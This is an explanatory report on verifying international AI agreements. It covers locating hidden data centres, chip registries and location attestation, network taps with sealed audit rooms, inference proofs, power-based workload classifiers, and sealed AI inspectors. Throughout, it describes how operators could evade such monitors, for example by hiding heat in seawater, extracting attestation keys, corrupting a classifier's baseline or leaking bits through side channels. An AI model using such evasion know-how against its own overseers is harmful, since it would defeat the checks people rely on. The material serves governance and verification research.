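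### Electricity use

Monitors could get meter readings from cooperating utilities, or steal them. Software would search the readings for high loads that stay almost constant day and night, exclude declared data centres, and rank the remaining addresses. A statistical filter could do much of this without AI.

The hidden site's 150 MW load would stand out from an ordinary office or shop, but not from every other business. Refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and some factories also run around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with individual sites drawing up to 500 MW, so a steady 150 MW load could easily be a mine. To tell which it was, somebody would have to visit the site or find out what equipment its owner had bought.

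Wasil and colleagues suggest that an evader might also keep the load out of the utility's records by putting the data centre inside a power plant. Monitors would then have to notice that the plant was delivering less electricity to the grid than its fuel use implied.

### Records, payments and notices

An AI system could translate customs declarations, company registers, bank reports, building permits and job advertisements, and work out when different names refer to the same company. It might report, for example, that one region had imported 40,000 more AI chips than its declared data centres could hold. A human investigator would then have to confirm that the chips arrived and find out who really received them.

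Governments already use people to do this work. Under the Blue Lantern programme, American officials check the buyers of defence exports before and after shipment. Wasil and colleagues describe a bank's suspicious-activity report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They argue from these precedents rather than from trials on AI hardware, so the examples show that the records can be useful, but not how much AI would add.

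Ordinary commercial secrecy will produce many false leads. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers in the United States often work through opaque holding companies for as long as possible. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC. A model that learned to treat shell companies as a sign of cheating would wrongly flag much of the American data-centre industry.

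AI tools already help people find data centres through public documents. When Epoch AI's researchers can't locate a site in satellite images, they use these tools to search for text that gives its address and for permits in local government databases. Air-quality permits are useful because they list the number and capacity of a site's backup generators. The researchers still do some of the searching by hand.

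A government that wants to hide a data centre can withhold the permit, or file a false one for a cold-storage warehouse. Its other records then have to match, and AI would be good at noticing mismatches, such as a warehouse that had ordered equipment for a 150 MW substation. Foreign records are probably better evidence, because a state can rewrite its own records fairly easily but has less control over those of exporters, banks and shipping companies abroad. If the state makes its own chips or uses old ones, as Wasil and colleagues warn, there may be few foreign records to check.

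Job advertisements are weaker evidence, because a sudden rise in local advertisements for cooling technicians and high-voltage electricians might indicate a new hospital rather than a data centre. But advertisements are cheap to collect and translate, and could help an analyst choose which images to buy.

### Insiders and the nuclear record

A technician who works at a data centre can reveal things that outside sensors cannot detect. Wasil and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers cash rewards, legal protection and secure reporting channels. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people received $83 million after a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch. Monitors could use AI to translate tips and compare them with other evidence, but people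 would have to judge whether sources were honest and protect them.

The government can reduce the risk by keeping the staff small and cutting off their contact with outsiders. To counter this, Wasil and colleagues suggest that monitors regularly interview employees in person, which requires the government's cooperation.

Nuclear inspectors have long relied on outside information. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the original nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. States later accepted rules that made it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspect sites, often after tips from national intelligence agencies. The strengthened system has had no known major failures, but it has faced few known attempts at serious cheating, and some failures may have gone undetected.

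The monitoring network for nuclear tests has a similarly good record. Its roughly 300 stations pick up sound waves, seismic waves and airborne particles, and analysts work out where they came from. Baker's assessment covers whole systems of sensors and people, so it doesn't isolate what machine learning contributes. The comparison also makes AI monitoring look more promising than it is, because a data centre, unlike a nuclear explosion, doesn't send out a signal that distant instruments can pick up.

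### Under the sea and under the ground

Wasil and colleagues expect infrared imaging to be particularly promising against concealed sites, but they also note that an evader could go underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues calculate how well water would hide it. If a current carries the heat away, the temperature rise is roughly

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × d),

where P is the heat released per second, C is the heat that warms a cubic metre of water by one degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the site across the current, and d is the depth over which the water mixes. With 200 MW, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres a second keeps the rise to 0.3°C. That is within the natural variation of the sea surface, and coastal currents are usually faster. A calm lake would be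 a poor choice, because a 150 MW site could warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer when only the top layer mixes.

Detecting the site by sound would also be difficult. Its transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but so do wind farms, offshore platforms and ships' generators. A listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which would usually put it inside the other state's territorial waters.

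The builders would have more trouble staying hidden. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. Software can match radar images of ships with the positions they broadcast, and flag a cable ship that has switched off its transmitter. Governments already use this technique to enforce sanctions and fishing rules. It would miss a cable laid before monitoring began, but repairs might bring ships back to the site.

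Teague and colleagues conclude that a large site is much harder to hide on the seabed than in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Technicians can walk into a mine to replace parts, and the builders can pass off the excavation as mining. Hiding a site in an industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and workers look normal there.

### Many small sites

An evader could also split the chips among smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how the visible signs become less noticeable as sites get smaller. The last column of the table gives the time each site would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, again assuming 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip.

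| H100s | Approximate power | What shows outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150–200 MW | Large cooling plant and a substation | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

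Satellite searches therefore start to miss data centres well above the smallest size a strict treaty would need to detect. A container of 100 H100s looks unremarkable, draws about as much power as a mid-sized business, and could still exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit within four months.

Larger training runs are harder to hide by spreading them across many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of small nodes. Technicians would have to visit each node to install and maintain it, and no government could be sure that every technician would keep the network secret. This is a good argument that a dispersed frontier run would be hard to conceal, but it is much weaker for a single container, which a few loyal people could maintain and which becomes more useful if dangerous systems need less compute.

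### Tracking the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across many data centres, so the size of any single building matters less. Chip production is also easy to watch because it has other bottlenecks besides ASML. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them.

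A chip registry would record each chip when it leaves the factory and update the entry as the chip goes through testing, packaging and installation. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry, and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. These steps don't need AI, since an ordinary database can detect when the same serial number appears in two places. AI might help inspectors watch the camera footage, pick out suspicious shipping papers, or decide which resellers to visit first. But somebody could copy a serial number onto a dead chip and sell the working one, so inspectors would have to test some chips as well as read their labels.

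The registry would also have to include chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. More work would probably identify many of the others, but might leave around a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the hidden site needs. Even 1 per cent of the total would be about 200,000 chips, twice what the site needs. If the parties tracked every new chip from then on, they would have to do this thorough search only once.

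### What signal delay can prove

A chip could also help to prove where it is through location attestation. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key stored inside it and sends back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply takes t milliseconds, the key can be no more than 150t kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a realistic limit is nearer 100t kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres and certainly within 1,500, so it can't be in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away.

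The delay sets only a maximum distance. An owner can make a nearby chip seem far away by slowing its reply, but can't make a distant chip seem near. So the method can show that a chip is close to where it should be, but it can't prove that a missing chip is in a forbidden country. It is also imprecise near borders. Johor Bahru in Malaysia, where Epoch AI lists a 473 MW data centre, is so close to Singapore that the extra distance would add only a fraction of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could hide.

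Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem is that an owner could extract the chip's private key, put it in a computer near the server, and move the chip anywhere. They think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. Manufacturers could build the mechanism into new chips or add a second processor beside older ones. The monitored state benefits because inspectors need no physical access and may learn only the chip's general location.

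Location attestation uses cryptography and accurate clocks, not AI. Software could look for groups of chips that all stopped reporting after a change of owner. But a chip may stop reporting because it is broken, switched off or smuggled, so someone has to check in person.

None of this would expose a forbidden run inside an ordinary cloud data centre. The building would look and use power like any other data centre, and every chip could be at its registered address. Even at sites it has mapped, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who is using the computers, because companies often keep their rental deals secret. To find the run, monitors would need evidence from inside the data centre about what the chips were computing.

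## Checking what declared data centres are running

Inspectors need evidence from inside a declared data centre, but no operator will show a rival its model weights, training code or customers' conversations. The operator therefore has to prove that the facility ran only permitted work while revealing almost nothing else about that work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into parts. Inspectors must check that declared models and outputs came from the computations the operator describes, and that those models, data and code obey the rules. They must also check that the declared work accounts for everything the known chips did, because an operator can describe some jobs truthfully and leave out others.

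### Recording traffic without reading it

The most detailed design comes from MIRI's technical governance team. Cankaya presents it in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* as a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes. The draft assumes that the operator and its government conspire to cheat, that the inspecting state and its companies conspire to steal secrets, and that neither side trusts chips made by the other.

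When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, it goes to a pod of perhaps a few hundred chips. All traffic in and out of the pod has to cross a monitored link, where a device called a network tap copies the traffic and calculates a hash of each group of data packets. A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data, or find other data that would produce it. The hash therefore commits the operator to its record of the traffic without revealing the contents.

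Inspectors receive only hashes of the traffic. The operator stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that matches the hashes to jobs.

The operator will worry that the inspectors' tap is sending out more than hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibre therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the tap transmits, and the operator recalculates the hashes to check that the tap sent nothing else. The operator's own relay then converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light's timing or wavelength. A second splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the relay passed on their hashes unchanged.

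At any later time, the inspectors can pick some hashes at random and send the list over a one-way link into an auditing room inside the data centre. The operator must supply the matching traffic and the details needed to rerun each job. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspecting state trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles the files and reruns the computation. It then screens the job against the rules, for instance by checking that it was inference and that the model was on an approved list. (Judging what a conversation was for is harder, and would probably need an AI inspector.)

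The clusters compare results before anything leaves the room. If the results match and show no problem, the outgoing message may contain only the hashes the inspectors asked about.

Rerunning a large model takes AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vouch for. So in each cluster, a much simpler processor gives the AI chip a job's inputs but not the output the operator claims, which prevents a sabotaged chip from passing the check by copying that output.

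If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters' results differ, the clusters release nothing, and the parties have to investigate.

This arrangement partly addresses Daley's worry about what future AI could extract from old records, because the inspectors' archive contains only hashes. Inspectors can also re-examine old records with better software, at least for as long as the operator must keep the traffic, so a cheat has to evade detection by tools that don't exist yet.

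### What the two sides still have to trust

Cankaya relies on glass fibre and one-way links because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip has no hidden function. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon. This adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The two sides would therefore jointly inspect only the optical parts and the enclosures, and each would rely on its own processors for everything else.

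They would still have to trust the physical security of the building. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor the outside perimeter, the cabling of the taps, who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors would visit occasionally to examine a random sample of the optical parts and confirm who made each device. Remote monitoring can't replace these visits, because somebody has to check that the sensors work as specified. Cankaya leaves open how to install the equipment securely and how to power the auditing room without creating a new leak.

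The taps record only what passes through the cables, so an operator might try to get information past them by radio, by sound or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much easier than stopping them altogether.

Limiting leaks to one kilobit a second would probably stop an operator from smuggling out a newly trained model, but not from smuggling out the written results of forbidden research. At that rate, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at four bits each, would take about 50 years to get out. But if each token (a word or part of a word) takes 17 bits, the same leak could carry about 60 tokens of text a second, or five million a day.

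The operator can tolerate far less leakage from the auditing room, because the inspectors' own programmable machines handle weights and customer data there. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. A malicious machine could also leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would make the clusters disagree and prevent a verdict. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many such faults to accept.

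### How many records to check

Let q be the fraction of records that hide forbidden work. If inspectors draw n records at random, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 1 per cent of records are forbidden (q = 0.01), the probability that 300 random samples all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one record in 1,000 is forbidden, 300 samples give them a 26 per cent chance, and they need about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more samples than a small one with the same share of forbidden records.

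Cheating slowly may not help an operator escape detection. Suppose a fleet has 200,000 chips, the size Cankaya uses as an example, and again assume 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip. The fleet performs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ban threshold, is about 6 per cent of one day's work. The operator could finish it in six days on 1 per cent of the chips, or in 19 months on 0.01 per cent. If the number of records is proportional to the amount of computation and inspectors check 300 a day, they will draw about 17 forbidden records on average in either case, because the slower run exposes fewer records each day but lasts longer.

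These figures assume that the audit correctly identifies every forbidden record it draws. If it identifies only half of them, the 95 per cent chance of detection falls to 78 per cent. Honest records can also fail the check. If one in 1,000 does so for technical reasons, an inspectorate that checks 300 a day will have at least one false alarm on about a quarter of days. Cankaya wants the parties to test for common errors beforehand and to agree on a series of further disclosures that would eventually establish whether a failure was due to a fault or an intention to cheat.

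The formula also assumes complete records. If forbidden work does not appear in the recorded traffic, q is zero and no number of samples will detect it.

One way to look for unrecorded work is to fill the chips' memory with random data and demand pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server can read its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds but takes one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A late answer suggests that the operator has moved the random data elsewhere to make room for something undeclared. Clearing a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, during which the pod couldn't serve customers. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a timing device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

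### When the rerun gives a different answer

Even an honest rerun may not match the original, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 101. AI chips do enormous numbers of additions in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, how the model is spread over several chips and the number of requests processed together. A tiny difference in the results can change one word of a reply, which can then change every word after it.

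Inspectors who demand a perfect match will accuse honest operators, but an operator can hide information in the variation if inspectors accept any small mismatch.

Cankaya proposes recording the conditions and reproducing them. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log just one extra number at each step. An emulator can then repeat the additions in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the emulator is an unoptimised proof of concept. A system called Verde instead fixes the order of operations and uses more precise numbers, so that several types of Nvidia chip give identical results.

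Other methods allow for differences in outputs. DiFR, which Cankaya also describes, tests statistically whether a reply is close enough to what the declared model would have produced. It can even detect that an operator has rounded the model's weights more coarsely than it declared. This may be enough to check compliance with a rule about which model is running. Inspectors who fear hidden messages have more reason to want an exact match, because it leaves no unexplained variation that could conceal a message.

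### Proofs instead of reruns

A zero-knowledge proof would make the auditing room unnecessary. It lets an operator prove to inspectors that a particular model produced a particular output without showing them the weights, so no foreign machine needs access to the secrets. Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing, so Cankaya treats this as a second plan, for use if the technique matures.

In November 2026 Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 and uses roughly 72 times as much computation as running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens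 is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

Inspectors would need far less computing power if they checked only a random sample of requests. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove about 9,300 such requests a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.03 per cent of that day's requests were misreported. Cankaya's own estimate, based on an older system and a smaller model, was only 108 proofs per chip per day, so the same assurance would have required more than 80 chips.

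FlashProve avoids the rounding problem by working on a version of the model that uses whole numbers, but this version can favour different tokens from the ordinary one. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that when researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, none matched at every position. An operator would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or settle for a looser check. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic describes verifying compliance with "AI pacing requirements" as one possible use. But a proof about one reply doesn't cover work for which the operator offers no proof, so inspectors would still need a way to account for the rest of the chips' time.

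### Recognising training from outside the chip

Training and inference leave different physical traces. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use tends to follow a regular rhythm. During inference, power use rises and falls with customers' requests. Training also sends far more data between chips. It needs more memory too, because the chips must store adjustments to the weights as well as the weights. Software trained on these patterns can classify a workload without seeing its content.

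In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws is enough to check its declared workload. A coil around the supply cable recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson fitted a model to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar without needing examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When the disguise was to alternate training with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

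It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site of 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but even one per chip every two weeks, which the data don't rule out, would mean about 7,000 a day across the site. Inspectors might do better to respond only when many neighbouring chips raise alarms together, since a large training run occupies many chips at once. This would fail if the false alarms had a common cause, such as a software update that changed how legitimate inference draws power.

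The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model while making the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, without raising false alarms on honest work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, and could rerun a sample of its jobs to check its contents. They would probably have to repeat this process whenever the operator changed its models or software.

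A perfect classifier of this kind would be nearly enough to enforce a ban on all training, but not an agreement that allows limited training. Lui (2026) says in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that researchers are increasingly interested in verifying inference first, and cautions against staking most technical and political effort on it. Verifying training is arguably harder. Cankaya's design for it requires either a sealed perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the fastest links between chips, and engineers don't yet know whether cheap optical taps will work on those links.

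### Two estimates of what is ready

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common project, and agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks if the sender accepted the danger of misuse. They cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but should be able to within those five years. The outlook is less certain for detecting AI emergencies, and poor for verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons. Most stabilisation regimes depend on rules about data-centre computation, so the report implies that governments would have to start building verification systems years before they needed them.

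Harack and colleagues propose two technical routes. One uses the confidential-computing features of some existing chips, which protect data during processing and can attest to what ran. The other adds new devices to the network, as Cankaya's proposal does. In both, the operator would send encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya prefers to keep even encrypted secrets inside the operator's building, which means protecting many auditing rooms instead of one.

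Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, without setting a date, and argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
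| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips and compare them with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Inspectors rerun some declared work and compare the total with measurements such as power use | They need new sensors and trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
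| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

If each layer independently missed half of all violations, the six together would miss one in 64. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some probably share weaknesses. Taps and sensors both rely on guarded premises and trusted computers, and a small, loyal staff could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. If the six layers offered only as much protection as three independent ones, they would miss one violation in eight.

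The two reports differ most over staff-based methods. Harack and colleagues think these are too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone, but useful because states can set them up quickly. Baker and colleagues use them for three of their six layers, while admitting that their effectiveness is unclear. The reports also differ in scope. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so inspectors must cover those too.

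The papers largely agree about hardware. Adding new security features to AI chips would take years, and a rival couldn't easily confirm that the features were harmless. Separate devices are more promising for chips already in use, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months of focused work. This estimate doesn't show that the devices would withstand an attack by a government. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around both the chip features and the devices until research has advanced substantially.

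### Prototypes in 2026

The system as a whole is still a design, but many of its parts resemble products already on the market. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya thinks research has mostly solved the problem of hashing traffic at full speed on simple hardware, but knows of no product that does it. The tap would also need a filter that strips hidden messages from traffic. The most advanced filter so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has built the version in fixed circuits that a treaty would probably require. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is testing optical taps and has run early experiments on wiping memory.

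The field is growing but still small. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss recomputation, sensors, confidential computing and cryptographic proofs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the people building the technology as a small group of engineers.

A review from December, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. Its author, who writes as David (in Somerville), is not an expert and used AI heavily, but his conclusion is consistent with the gaps Cankaya lists. He expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to fall back on shutting down data centres.

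## AI inspectors that read secrets and report only a verdict

Rerunning a job can confirm which model produced an output, but not what the output was for. If an agreement bans certain kinds of AI research, somebody has to read the code, the experiment logs and perhaps the researchers' messages. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI systems could do this reading as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak. The two sides would agree on a model and a question, seal the model in a machine with the confidential material, let out only the answer, and then wipe the machine.

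Rivals who need an answer that depends on their secrets usually look for a third party they all trust. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model in that role. In its simplest example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt asking which of two numbers is bigger, and rules that the inputs must be whole numbers and the output must be either "first" or "second".

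Cryptographers solved the millionaires' problem decades ago without an AI model, but a model is useful when the input is a large body of code and the question is in ordinary language. In another of the paper's examples, a regulator and a company agree on a prompt that asks whether the company stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model reads the code and the database, and can answer only YES or NO.

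### Setting up an inspection

The parties first have to choose a model and make sure that nobody swaps it. Each side will want to examine the weights, so the model will probably have to be open for anyone to download. To detect a swap, the parties can hash the weights and have the machine sign the hash when it loads them. Duddu and He (2026) built a working version in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, and measuring a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters this way took about a minute.

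But a state could also run its own copy of an open model in private and try different ways of presenting forbidden work until the model passed it. Scher and Thiergart suggest the opposite arrangement for checking what people use a model for, in which one country writes a classifier that the other must run, and hides its workings. This makes cheating harder to practise, but the second country then has to show its secrets to a program it can't examine, protected only by the limit on what the program may send out. As a compromise, the two countries might agree on a list of open models and draw one by lot after the operator has committed, by hash, to the evidence. The operator would then need a disguise that worked on every model on the list.

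Governments would find it harder to agree on the question to put to the model than on the model itself. One draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website If Anyone Builds It, would forbid activities that "materially advance toward" artificial superintelligence. A language model would give an answer about whether an activity does this, but neither government could predict that answer. Scher and Thiergart point out that a broad rule, such as a ban on all content about cybersecurity, is easier to enforce than a ban on content for offensive cyber operations, which requires judging intent. Negotiators could make the answers to a narrow question more predictable by attaching a few hundred examples that both sides had labelled and measuring how often the model's answers matched the labels.

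They would have to revise the examples often. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997.

The parties could isolate the model in something like the guarded auditing room that Cankaya proposes for reruns. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a stricter version, in which engineers build an open model into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, and put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The chip would be easy to wipe because its memory would lose its contents when the power goes off. The paper warns that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips can't themselves guarantee that their memory is confidential or that nothing remains in it afterwards. Operators would have to isolate the machines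 by external means and repeatedly switch them off and on, which is expensive.

An AI inspector's output can be very small. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an auditing computer that would send out only a signed message confirming that an exchange with a model complied with the treaty and that a rerun had reproduced it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that an AI auditor also report whether it had good access to the data and whether anybody had tried to distort its conclusions. A treaty could limit the report to three possible answers: no breach found, refer for review, and insufficient access. One answer a week would carry at most about 82 bits a year, which is less than five tokens of text at Cankaya's rate of 17 bits per token.

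The timing of an answer can also leak information, because a model takes longer to write a longer reply. Duddu and He make every reply take the same time, and a treaty could release verdicts on a fixed schedule. The parties should also fix the questions in advance, because a state that could choose twenty yes-or-no questions one after another could pick out one possibility from a million.

Appeals are difficult if the machine keeps no data from the inspection. As in Cankaya's design, the operator could keep the evidence, while the inspectors keep hashes of the evidence and the model. Rerunning the model under the original conditions could then show that nobody had tampered with the verdict, but it would repeat any mistake the model had made.

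A useful appeal needs new evidence, another model or human reviewers. Forethought's sketch of automated arbitration between private parties includes all three. A party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review with further evidence or a larger fee for human auditors, and can go to court as a last resort. Scher and Thiergart would send anything their classifier flags to a multinational committee whose computers have no outside connection. Every false alarm would therefore show the committee's members some of an honest operator's secrets, which the AI inspector was supposed to protect.

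### Compared with proofs and people

A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics to guarantee that the answer is correct and the data stays private. But somebody must first write the rule as an exact computation, which is possible for "this reply came from this model" but not for "this project is trying to make training more efficient". Shumailov and colleagues accept that an AI inspector's guarantees are weaker, because they rest on experience of how the inspector behaves. They think this is partly unavoidable, since human language is too imprecise for every question to be written as a mathematical function.

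The other difference is speed. In principle, the parties could run the AI inspector itself under encryption, so that the secrets would stay hidden even from the machine running it. Duddu and He cite a system that does this for a model with 7 billion parameters and takes about five minutes per token, so a 100-token explanation would take more than eight hours. FlashProve is far faster because it only proves that a computation was correct, without hiding the data from the operator's own machine. A sealed room avoids this delay, but the parties must then trust the room.

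Countries have long used human inspectors to check compliance with treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other directly 95 per cent of the time. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every departing truck for a banned missile. Inspectors of AI often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which takes rarer expertise. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to hire such engineers, and those it did hire might later take what they had seen to a competitor.

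Lawfare argues that all parties can inspect a machine inspector's code down to the last byte and prove it correct for its purpose, which they can't do with a human inspector. It describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organisations could inspect shared code and then run it on private data that none of them revealed. The argument works for ordinary programs but is much weaker for a language model, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and people can't tell from reading them how it will judge a particular project.

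In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. They doubt that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has yet produced evidence that all AI experts would accept. Two governments could therefore agree on exactly which model to use and still be unable to prove that it was fair.

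Human inspectors can also notice a locked door or a nervous engineer. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could start interviewing AI researchers within a year, but guessed that confidential inspections by AI systems would take one to four years to develop. An early agreement would probably have to rely on interviews and use AI to decide what to ask about.

### A worked example: a ban on some automated research

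Suppose an agreement lets companies use AI agents to write software for customers and to make chatbots cheaper to run, but bans using them to discover ways of training models with less compute. Inspectors can't tell from compute counts whether a company complies. A thousand experiments of 10¹⁹ FLOP each add up to only 10²² FLOP, MIRI's threshold for approval, and each experiment is far below it. The agents' work looks like any other inference. Baker and colleagues take the set of tests for judging compliance as given, so their six layers don't supply one. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal based on MIRI's research, acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work.

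An inspection might begin with a list of the company's automated research projects. Network taps would already have recorded hashes of the agents' traffic. Inspectors would pick projects at random, and the company would load each project's plan, transcripts, code and experiment results into the sealed machine. The model would work out what each experiment had varied and measured. It would also compare the records with the chip time the project had used. If the records described a few small tests but the project had used a thousand chips for a week, the model would report insufficient access.

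The agreed question should probably be about the experiments rather than their purpose, because a company can write an innocent purpose into any plan. For example, it could be "Did this project test a change to a training method and measure how much compute it saved?" That answer is harder to fake, because researchers who want to know whether a method saves compute have to measure it somewhere. But the question would also cover a team trying to train weather models with less compute, and it would miss a project that was honestly trying to make chatbots run faster and found a trick that also worked for training. Negotiators would have to decide such cases beforehand and add them to the examples.

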